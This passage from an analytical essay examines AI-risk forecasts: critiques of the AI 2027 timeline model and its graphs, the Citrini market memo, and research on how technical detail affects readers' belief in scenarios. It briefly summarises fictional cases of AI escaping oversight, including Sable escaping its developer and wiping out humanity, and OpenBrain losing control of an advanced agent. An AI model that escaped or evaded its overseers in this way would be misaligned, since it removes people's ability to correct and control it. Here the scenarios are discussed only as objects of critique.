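Two months after the supplement that Marcus praised was published, titotal (2025) examined it much more closely in a long post, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, going through its equations and computer code. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI but builds models for a living.

The forecast starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds a given share of the time. When Lifland and Jurkovic wrote, the best public system succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people 15 minutes. They estimated that this "time horizon" was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half,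 while Lifland put it at ten years. They gave a probability of 40% and 45% respectively to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that assumption, the number of months needed for *n* doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As *n* increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 45 months. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, and leaving out the supplement's other adjustments, the figures are:

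| Time horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | about 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | about 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Any length, however long | no limit | no limit | less than 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but because doubling times shrink, it delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. Titotal pointed out that the starting point hardly matters either. The curve reaches infinity around the end of 2028 even if today's systems can only do tasks that take a nanosecond. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026. But the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened,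 moved to 2035, partly because the simulation also included slower forms of growth.

titotal found little reason to choose this curve, though a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's arguments for it was that companies were releasing their models sooner after training them. But that would make progress look faster than it was, because older models had existed for months before outsiders could measure them. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The forecasters had also treated the 10% figure as certain, although the result depends heavily on it.

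### Graphs that did not show the model

The story includes a graph of past time horizons, with a curve extending them towards superhuman coding in 2027. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the forecasting model had not produced this curve, which he had meant only to give "a rough sense" of the model. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph left out the two oldest systems, which fitted the curve less well, and showed the newest at 30 minutes instead of 15. After Lifland compared the curve with real runs of the simulation, he agreed that it was not representative. By then Alexander had shared a version of the curve as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had noted that a new measurement was consistent with it.

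The supplement's other method had a similar problem. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and it implied that AI systems would match the best humans in 2026. But instead of that result, the simulation used a range of dates that each forecaster entered himself. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal called the write-up false on this point. He corrected himself because a table did list the ranges, but he still found the write-up misleading.

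These cases differ from the cold-drug experiments, where the bar chart repeated figures from the text. A reader who decided that the curve in the AI 2027 graph fitted the measurements well was judging a curve that was not used in the forecast. One commenter on the story wrote that the article had made the timeline feel more plausible, and also asked why the graph did not show an ordinary exponential, which would have delayed everything by years. One of the authors answered that they had formed their views before METR published its graph.

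To show how weakly METR's measurements constrain forecasts, titotal drew six curves, none of which he endorsed. Each fits the measurements if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of them. Their predictions for when superhuman coding will arrive range from less than a year away to never.

### The reply and the revisions

The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding errors and published a detailed *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They admitted "a few outright errors", including one in how the program calculated AI's growing contribution to AI research. In an example where AI makes progress 1.1 times faster at the start and 8.5 times faster once the superhuman coder arrives, the halfway speedup should have been 1.87, according to a correction later added to the supplement, but the program used 3.06. This mistake by itself had brought the superhuman coder's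 predicted arrival forward by about nine months, and someone reading only the prose could not have found it.

The corrections, together with changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the team's own, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. At the end of 2025 the team replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that full automation of coding will take about three to five years longer than the earlier model predicted.

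The forecasters conceded that their original thinking about the shape of the curve was underdeveloped, but they now wanted to give even more weight to shrinking doubling times. They argue that an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must eventually speed up. They also think that longer tasks depend more on planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over from a one-year task to a two-year task. These arguments give some reason to expect faster growth eventually, but they don't show that it had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before.

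The authors also agreed that many curves fit the data. They argued that the alternative to a flawed model is a guess without a model, and that people must guess anyway in decisions such as whether to spend years at law school. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a reply by another reader, likewise accepts much of titotal's technical case but argues that he is too confident about its implications. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that titotal sometimes asks for too close a match with past data.

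A more basic disagreement is about how people should use such a model. titotal objects less to rough models than to attaching them to a short story that goes viral, because casual readers may see the graphs and assume the forecast is rigorous. In a comment on Mowshowitz's article, someone who had worked on the scenario defended its presentation, saying he thought few accessible works try as hard to be compelling only if their claims are true. The supplements and the prize money for critics support his defence, but the graph that didn't come from the model counts against it.

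### Missing reasoning and faulty reasoning

Marcus and titotal both argue that the scenario looks more scientific than it is, but their criticisms call for different responses. Marcus says that reasoning is missing, so the authors would have to supply it, for example by explaining how a model could learn to judge research that nobody can check. According to titotal, the reasoning is there but faulty, so the authors can correct the code, or change or defend the curve.

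Marcus and titotal make different criticisms, and answering one does little to answer the other. Even if the date were forecast perfectly, Marcus could still ask how OpenBrain got from Agent-2 to Agent-3. Similarly, titotal could still ask why neuralese should arrive in 2027 rather than 2035, even given a convincing account of it.

In the steps of AI 2027 that Marcus criticizes, names like "neuralese recurrence" and numbers like 200,000 copies can make the breakthrough seem explained to readers. The forecast's equations and about 300 lines of code may have impressed people who never looked at them, but they also allowed titotal to find the errors. If AI 2027 had said only that superhuman coding seemed likely by 2027, its forecast would have been no better, and nobody could have traced nine months of it to a mistake in a formula.

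### Plausible parts, unlikely whole

A reader can find every important element of AI 2027 believable and still not expect it to come true. Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, argues in The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) that companies and countries will very plausibly rush ahead for fear of their competitors, and that advanced AI will very plausibly behave unpredictably. But he thinks the scenario as a whole is unlikely because it is one possibility among many. His view fits the conjunction rule and suggests that detail need not lead a careful reader to confuse plausibility with probability.

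The dates matter little to Novella, who worries mainly about the direction of events. He suggests adding 20 years to the timeline and asks whether that makes anyone feel much better. titotal critiques only a forecast of when one kind of AI will arrive, so the critique hardly affects readers like Novella.

His summary also gets many details wrong. He writes that China steals technology from Agent-1, but in the story it steals Agent-2. He writes that OpenBrain loses control of Agent-3 and considers going back to Agent-2, but in the story the safety team wants to replace Agent-4 with Agent-3. He also mistakenly describes neuralese as "a new and more efficient computer language". None of these mistakes affects his conclusion. He seems to have remembered the race, the loss of control and the order of events. One blogger can't show how readers in general remember scenarios, but he evidently didn't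 need to remember the details correctly to think the story was worth worrying about.

The authors do not claim that each detail is likely either. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any specific answer will be unlikely, and recalls giving the goal under discussion perhaps 10% or 20%. In November 2025 the authors added a note about the year in the title, saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI as capable as people, but that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 10% chance in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and less in each year after that. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives a 72% chance that the event will come later or never. A story has to choose one date, and readers who don't open the supplements may think it is the date the authors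 expect.

### The Citrini memo

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published a 7,000-word memo about an economic collapse caused by AI agents. According to The Business Times column *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is*, unemployment in the memo's scenario reaches 10.2% by June 2028. The software company ServiceNow loses 15% of its contracts, and its shares fall 18% by October 2026. The columnist attributed some of the memo's force to this "unnerving specificity" and its emotional language.

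The unemployment figure of 10.2% looks like an official statistic because governments usually report unemployment to one decimal place. But even someone sure that a severe slump was coming would have no reason to choose 10.2% over 10.1% or 10.3%. If she thought every value from 8.0% to 12.0% was equally likely, she would give 10.2% a chance of 1 in 41. The exact figure matters little, since 9.8% would be just as alarming. The loss of contracts at ServiceNow adds more to the argument because it describes how AI might hurt a real company, though the argument would still hold if the loss were 10% or 20%.

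In the 24 hours after publication, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell more than 1%, and IBM's shares had their worst fall in 25 years. The columnist wrote that markets reacted as if the imagined future had already happened. Micah Melling, a data scientist, goes further in AI and Faith's *A Guide to Reading AI Speculative Pieces*, saying the memo caused a dip in the market.

The timing alone can't show that the memo caused the fall in share prices. A one-day fall of 1% is common, share prices respond to many pieces of news at once, and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without the memo. Even if the memo did move prices, its decimals may not have been the reason. Investors may have found its general argument convincing, or they may have sold without believing it because they expected others to sell.

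Citrini called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", which irritated the columnist because it let the firm make improbable claims without defending them. The columnist thought AI 2027 at least stood behind its claims. The label may have little effect on readers if Appel and Malečkar's finding about stories labelled as fiction also applies to the memo. Melling argues that a disclaimer at the beginning is not enough and that writers should keep returning to how events could turn out differently. The political scientist Henry Farrell complains more broadly, in Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, that scenarios like AI 2027 are thought experiments, which can help people think about the unknown but cause trouble when policymakers treat them as reliable predictions.

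Melling also warns that one faulty detail can undermine every prediction that follows from it, but only if the detail is essential to the scenario. His example is the claim that only the best AI models can defend against cyberattacks by other AI models. If ordinary precautions such as stricter access controls also work, a scenario built on that claim has to change.

### A story beside an argument

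*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, separates its story from its reasoning more clearly. Most of the book argues directly that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. The middle part tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one way this extinction could happen. They argue that the outcome is much easier to predict than the route, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat him.

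If they are right, the book's conclusion doesn't depend on the details of Sable's escape, even though the story does. A critic who proves that one of Sable's steps is impossible has ruled out only that route. To damage the wider argument, the critic would have to show that every other route needs the same step. But the story can't strengthen the argument just by being vivid, and a reader who finds Sable far-fetched may dismiss the argument too.

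AI 2027 is more exposed to criticism of its details because it tries to predict how and when events will unfold, as well as how they will end. When titotal found errors in the timing, the forecast had to change. A similar correction to Sable's story would not require Yudkowsky and Soares to change their conclusion, so anyone who wants to test it has to examine the argument chapters.

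## What have studies of scenario readers found?

The reactions to *AI 2027* and the Citrini memo came from critics, bloggers and investors who had their own reasons for reading. Researchers have also surveyed larger groups after showing them texts about AI risk, mostly to find out which texts raise concern. None of these studies compares the same scenario with and without technical detail, so they offer only indirect evidence about how the detail affects plausibility.

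### Texts for AI experts

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers, all recently published at one of the field's main conferences, to read or watch several introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, on a scale from 1 to 7. They preferred *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which many people already worried about AI admire, came last. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophical or speculative arguments.

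Gates and Burns concluded that technical texts written by and for machine-learning researchers would suit this audience better. But the texts differed in more than technical content. Steinhardt barely mentions catastrophe, so a researcher could agree with him without accepting anything alarming. He also has a standing in the field that Cotra and Carlsmith lack, and one commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Status can't explain everything, because a talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, also did well, although the participants knew that Gates was running the survey.

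A better comparison comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field randomly assigned each expert one of four passages:

- Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals
- Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, which is mostly about technologies other than AI
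- a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions no existential risk and served as a baseline

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Their opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the passages.

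The study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal. A simple comparison of two groups that small will usually miss any difference below about 0.6 standard deviations, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by only 0.18 among people who saw a single version. The passages also differed in author, subject and argument, so even a clear difference would not have shown the effect of technical detail.

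The experts' comments are more informative. When Field asked what was least plausible about the reading, one complained of naive extrapolation "from a graph/set of datapoints". Another mocked the reasoning from "OOM-level improvements" (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten) and compared it to predicting human-level intelligence from the number of transistors on a chip. Both objected to what the writer inferred from the figures, but neither disputed the figures. Field published only a selection of comments, so we can't tell from them how common this reaction was.

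### Short arguments and a talk

Brief arguments can show how far readers change their estimates without a story to absorb them. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of the American public, with about 570 participants in total. They estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate.

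In the first poll, each argument was followed by counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the main poll of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The average rise was about 1.3%, presumably percentage points. The counterarguments probably explain much of the difference, but AI Impacts compared separate polls rather than randomly assigning people within one. It calls the work "small and scrappy".

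AI Impacts included a decoy among the eleven arguments, the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and introduced it like the others as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument, but it ranked third from last in raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut an estimate of 26% to zero. Asking readers only how compelling a scenario is may therefore reveal little about whether they expect it to happen.

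People who answered by choosing from buttons marked with ranges also gave substantially lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A number in the text may have had a similar effect. The argument that did worst at raising estimates cited expert opinion and gave 5% as an example of how likely experts think extinction is. A commenter suggested that this figure pulled estimates down towards it, which is possible because the median initial estimate across the polls was 11%. If so, a precise figure meant to alarm readers could reassure those whose own estimates were higher.

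A live event shifted people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience then asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the likelihood that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

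| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the topic. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates moved further. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The fall among experts is based on just two people.

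No comparison group heard a different talk, so some attendees may have changed their answers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and knew what the survey was about. They had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and they rated their prior familiarity only afterwards. Kestin and Soares did not vary what the audience heard, so the study cannot establish whether any particular argument, or technical detail, caused the change. But the gap between newcomers and experts is a good reason for any study of scenarios to report the two groups' results separately.

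### Victims, statistics and everyday worries

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. The story about each risk had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about individuals raised it slightly more.

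Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. A graph caption in the summary gives the opposite result, but this is probably a mistake because the text and the statistical analysis agree. The analysis attributes about 0.04 of the 0.06-point difference in concern to vividness. This doesn't prove that vividness caused the difference, because the experiment varied the type of victim and only measured how vivid the stories seemed. Sympathy for the victim might have raised both concern and the vividness ratings.

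The statistical stories contained numbers, which are a kind of technical detail, but they also lacked an individual to care about, so either difference could explain the result. To isolate the effect of the numbers, Ward and colleagues would have needed to add the same figures to some of the stories about individuals. They also measured concern, which can rise without readers thinking the harm any more likely.

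*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports another test of messages, in which 1,063 Americans read short messages in sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes and were similar in length. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about "tangible" harms, meaning harms close to people's lives, whether or not they are described in detail. Losing a job is tangible even if the message includes no details about how or when it will happen, while the 48,000 chips in the second blackout story are specific but remote from most readers' lives. The researchers also say that the public finds *AI 2027* unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth, but they did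 not show anyone a passage from it to test this. Their respondents were choosing messages that might lead them to act, rather than judging whether a forecast was believable.

### A 14-month wait for a doctor

The best evidence of how a particular detail can both help and hurt comes from a study in which people used AI to write stories about other risks. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that asks people about their circumstances and writes the opening of a story in which a future event affects them. As people continue the story, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

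The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. In the story, cuts to grants that train medical specialists had left the participant waiting 14 months for an appointment. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. Some participants in each experiment instead read an expert-written story on the same topic, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the people who wrote about the risk scored.

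| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt to their own lives | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| | Writing about something else | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for action on the issue | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| | Writing about something else | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had firmer views on science funding, which the news covers far more often. The effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the topic, as in the Harvard study. The experiments don't show which part of the program was responsible, because it personalised the story, supplied concrete details and involved people in the writing all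 at once. The expert's story about science funding was also very different, describing a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment.

The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both when participants said what had worked and when they said what hadn't. Some found that it made the consequences of the cuts easy to imagine, while others thought it was far too long, especially for a disease like cancer. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a specificity-credibility trade-off. A definite claim is easier to picture than a vague one like "a long wait", but it is also easier to reject.

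Some participants accepted that patients might wait 14 months but did not believe that funding cuts would be the reason, so changing the number would not have answered their objection. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive complaints were about implausibility, and some participants rejected the scale of the whole event. One found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". About 17% of the complaints were that the story described personal disruption without explaining how the attack had caused it or how better policy could prevent it.

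The trade-off is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on what people said afterwards. Everyone who wrote about science funding started from the same 14-month wait, so we can't compare them with people given a vaguer or shorter one. The figure might have made the story more or less convincing overall. People also complained more about implausibility in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed more, so complaints don't show that a story failed. A direct test would randomly give people "a long wait", "four months" or "14 months" and leave the rest of the story unchanged.

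Readers also differ in which details they can recognise as false. Two participants in the satellite experiment reported that the program had invented personal details, including a call to an aunt who had died. Any other reader would have found the call unremarkable. Similarly, a wrong response time in the second blackout story would bother few readers except grid engineers.

### Scenarios written for planners

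Scenario planners began studying readers long before *AI 2027*. In *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) asks why people who had no part in writing a scenario take it seriously or dismiss it. Drawing on philosophy, psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, she proposes a model in which a scenario's perceived plausibility depends on how its story is told, how its parts fit together, how credible its sources and methods seem, and the reader's worldview and style of thinking. Her book *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020) adds an experimental study.

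Under her model, technical detail could affect readers in several ways. The shared software in the third blackout story helps the parts fit together by connecting the first failure to the second. The chip count in the second story doesn't link any events, but it may make the writer seem more credible. A reader who distrusts large technology companies might find either story plausible before reaching the details. A study that measures only how plausible readers find a scenario can't separate these influences.

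Other researchers have asked whether scenarios make people more confident in their own forecasts. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, tested this on 186 people, who read one scenario, two or none before forecasting how a quantity, such as Chicago's murder rate, would change over 50 years. Reading any scenario made them more confident. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one, although planners often use several scenarios together hoping to prevent overconfidence in any one future.

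Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence from uncertainty, which they measured by asking people for a range likely to contain the true value. The number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty but did not reduce their confidence. A reader of an AI scenario might similarly feel surer of her forecast without being able to give a narrower range of dates.

In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made more extreme forecasts from a best-case or worst-case scenario, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen the opposite scenario. *AI 2027* has one hopeful and one disastrous ending, so reading the hopeful one might make readers' expectations from the disastrous one more pessimistic. But the study used numerical forecasts, and nobody seems to have tested whether the effect occurs with the endings of a story.

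Other studies have found that scenarios reduce confidence. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. They were forecasting matters they knew about, such as a company's market share. Studies that found a fall in confidence also tended to have people work out scenarios for themselves, whereas Kuhn and Sniezek's participants read what someone else had written, as readers of a published AI scenario do.

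Experts using scenarios for real decisions may react differently from students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied transport executives and officials who were advising American agencies on roads, railways and ports. Each expert read a randomly assigned scenario, written as a detailed narrative with charts, and discussed it with others who had read the same one. Later they all learned about the other scenarios. In two of the workshops, 55% and 69% of their judgements changed in some way, but overall confidence stayed about the same.

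The changes depended on the content of the scenario. Experts tended to become more favourable to a proposed railway line if it was useful in the future they had read about, and less favourable if it was wasteful there. Averages can therefore hide substantial changes in opposite directions. Phadnis and colleagues had no group that discussed the investments without scenarios, and they did not ask the experts how likely the scenarios were. The experts also received the narrative and charts together, along with a day of discussion, so the study can't show what effect the charts had on their own.

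### An experiment on detail and reasoning

No published experiment appears to have varied technical detail and the quality of reasoning separately in an AI scenario. The research on irrelevant neuroscience offers a model, since it crossed good and bad explanations with the presence or absence of brain science. The same two-by-two design would work for the blackout story, with each reader seeing one of four versions. The versions might differ in a passage like this:

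| | Plain | With technical detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The backup controllers ran the same software as the main system, so the fault that stopped the main system stopped them too. | The backup controllers, with a response time of 30 milliseconds, ran the same software as Corvane-4, so the fault that stopped its 48,000 chips stopped them too. |
| **Circular reasoning** | The backup controllers did not take over from the main system, because they failed to replace it when it stopped. | The backup controllers, with a response time of 30 milliseconds, did not take over from Corvane-4, because they failed to replace it when its 48,000 chips stopped. |

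The added details are incidental and identical in both rows, so they give readers no reason to expect a blackout. If readers' estimates rise anyway, the researchers will know that the detail persuaded people without strengthening the argument. A mechanism such as the shared software would not work as an added detail because it would also change the reasoning.

The versions with technical detail are also longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. The researchers could control for this by adding non-technical details, such as the colour of the control room, to the plain versions. They would also need several scenarios, because a result from one story might depend on something peculiar to it. Before the experiment, engineers should confirm that the technical details are realistic and that the reasoning meant to be sound is sound.

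Suppose that readers estimate in how many of 100 futures a week-long blackout happens by 2032, and that the averages come out like this:

| | Plain | With technical detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | 12 | 12 |
| **Circular reasoning** | 6 | 9 |

In this invented result, technical detail adds 3 futures when the reasoning is circular and none when it is sound. The difference between these two effects, called the interaction, is 3. An interaction like this would suggest that detail partly makes up for missing reasons. If detail had added 3 futures in both cases, there would be no interaction, and readers would be responding to detail regardless of how good the reasoning was.

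Readers should answer separate questions about how well they can picture the blackout, whether it could happen, and in how many of 100 possible futures it would. They should also rate how well the story explains the blackout and how much they trust the writer, because irrelevant detail might affect these ratings more than the estimate. Asking how confident they are in their estimate would show whether detail makes them surer without changing it. They should type their estimates instead of choosing from ranges, since the ranges offered can influence the answers. A fifth group, given only a sentence saying that a blackout might happen, would show how much of any increase comes from reading a story at all.

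The researchers could test the specificity-credibility trade-off by asking readers to mark every sentence they doubt. If a detail raised 60 readers' estimates by 2 futures each and lowered 30 others' by 4 each, the average change would be zero, just as it would be if nobody had noticed the detail. If the readers who marked the detail also gave lower estimates, that would be some evidence that the two effects had cancelled out.

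An experiment like this needs many readers. For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of detail of *d* standard deviations, with four equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the total number is roughly:

N = 4 × (2.8 / d)²

Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.18, the effect of irrelevant neuroscience when people see only one version, takes about 970 readers. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many, or about 3,900. The effect of neuroscience on agreement was only 0.09, and detecting an effect that small would take four times as many readers in each case. A study of a few hundred people could therefore miss a real but modest effect of detail on belief.

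Researchers should also compare readers by expertise, which they should measure before anyone reads the story. A short test would be better than self-description, because an expert on machine learning may know nothing about power grids. If technical detail works by making the writer seem knowledgeable, it should impress lay readers whether or not the scenario's reasoning is circular, and have less effect on grid engineers, who can see that the detail is irrelevant. If it works by obscuring circular reasoning, it should make only the circular versions seem more plausible, mainly to readers who can't spot the circularity themselves.

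Recruiting 970 experts will be hard. Field emailed 1,090 people to get 111 responses, and at that rate the researchers would have to contact about 9,500. They could learn more from each expert by asking them to read four different scenarios, one from each cell of the table. But seeing several versions might exaggerate the effect of detail, as it seems to have done in the neuroscience experiments.

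## When does detail count as evidence for a scenario?

An experiment could show whether technical detail sways readers, but not whether it should. In court, detail is often a good reason to believe a witness. A witness who remembers that the car was green, had a dented door and turned left at the bakery is easier to believe than one who remembers only a car, because someone who was not there would probably get one of those details wrong. A forecaster has not seen the future, so she has to invent such details whether her forecast is good or bad, and they do not help readers judge which it is. Details about the future can still be evidence, but for other reasons.

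### What a worked-out path can show

A writer can refute the claim that something can't happen by describing one way it could, in which every step is possible, even if none is likely. For example, if someone says a software fault could never black out a country for a week because every grid has backups, the writer can describe a blackout in which the backups run the same software as the main systems. But this shows only that the probability is above zero. It could be one in ten or one in a million.

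A step in a scenario has better support if something like it has already happened. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary by a professor, orders five extinction scenarios roughly from vague to precise and argues that the more precise ones are also more probable. The conjunction fallacy applies only when one scenario is another with details added. A bioweapon attack and a takeover by paperclip-making machines are different events, so the one with more evidence behind it can be likelier. For bioweapons, the commentary cites Stanford researchers who used an AI model to create 16 new viruses. They sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which posted the viruses back in test tubes. The experiment shows that an AI's design can be turned into an actual virus, but not that any virus could kill everyone.

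Writing out the steps can also reveal a cause that the writer had missed. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo gives an example from "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he published in 2021. Going year by year, he had to ask what would happen once everyone was talking to chatbots. People would ask the chatbots about their feelings, so companies might train them to give dull, approved answers, and customers might then demand more personality. The idea could still be wrong, but he says he would not have thought of it without the exercise.

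Specific numbers can expose a contradiction in a scenario. *AI 2027* states both the size of the stolen file and the number of parameters in the model, so readers can discover that the file is too small to contain the model. They could not have discovered this if the scenario had said only that spies copy the model.

Another advantage of a dated claim is that it can be shown to be false. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with experts whose predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. He tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Waiting can't confirm a forecast that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it. But Tetlock is now involved in a project that also estimates the chance of smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, and survivors could check those forecasts.

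A scenario's dates can also push its critics to make dated predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls *AI 2027* "way off" and describes looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, then realising that gloating wouldn't count without a public prediction. It therefore makes several, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of that year.

### Writing forward

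"What 2026 Looks Like" seems to have begun at a workshop run by AI Impacts, where Kokotajlo then worked. Participants had limited time to write short pieces about the future. Many treated this as a fiction exercise and described a day in somebody's life. Kokotajlo wrote a timeline of dated events starting in the present, because he wanted to predict what would happen rather than to entertain or prove a point. By his rough estimate, he then spent two months of half-time work turning it into a blog post. Five people spent more than half a year on *AI 2027*.

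The later team also worked forward. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. When the story reached 2027 and became hard to predict, they stopped to run wargames, in which people play governments and companies and respond to one another's moves. They ran about 25 of these and collected comments from over 100 people. They took ideas from the games but didn't copy any game's outcome, and they wrote the hopeful ending after finishing the disastrous one.

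Kokotajlo's favourite surprise came from one of the games, in which the players had their superhuman AI systems build a reliable lie detector for people. This made a treaty between the United States and China easier to enforce, since each side could question the other's leaders about cheating. But the president also used the device to test his own officials for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

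Writers who start from a chosen ending tend to pick causes that lead there. Working forward makes them ask what the people in the story would do next, and they may reach a different ending. This only partly protects against the bias, because after one draft they know where the story went. Players also bring their own assumptions to a wargame. The people who imagined a lie detector learned what might follow from having one, but not whether it would work.

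Politics was harder to predict. In the jasmi.news interview, Sun pointed out that the team had published detailed forecasts of computing power but none of elections or Chinese policy. Kokotajlo answered that they had asked people in Washington and nobody knew. The scenario has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election because that was the team's best guess, and Kokotajlo advised against reading much into it.

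### "Something like this"

Kokotajlo expects events to broadly resemble the story, but he told Sun that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small". Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific possibility is worthwhile even if it is unlikely.

On this reading, a scenario stands for all the futures that resemble it. How likely they are depends on how much resemblance the writer asks for. Here are some invented figures for the blackout story in which the main and backup systems share software:

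| What has to happen | Futures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Every event, exactly as told | 1 |
| A fault in shared software cuts the power for several days | 20 |
| A grid run by AI has a serious blackout | 150 |

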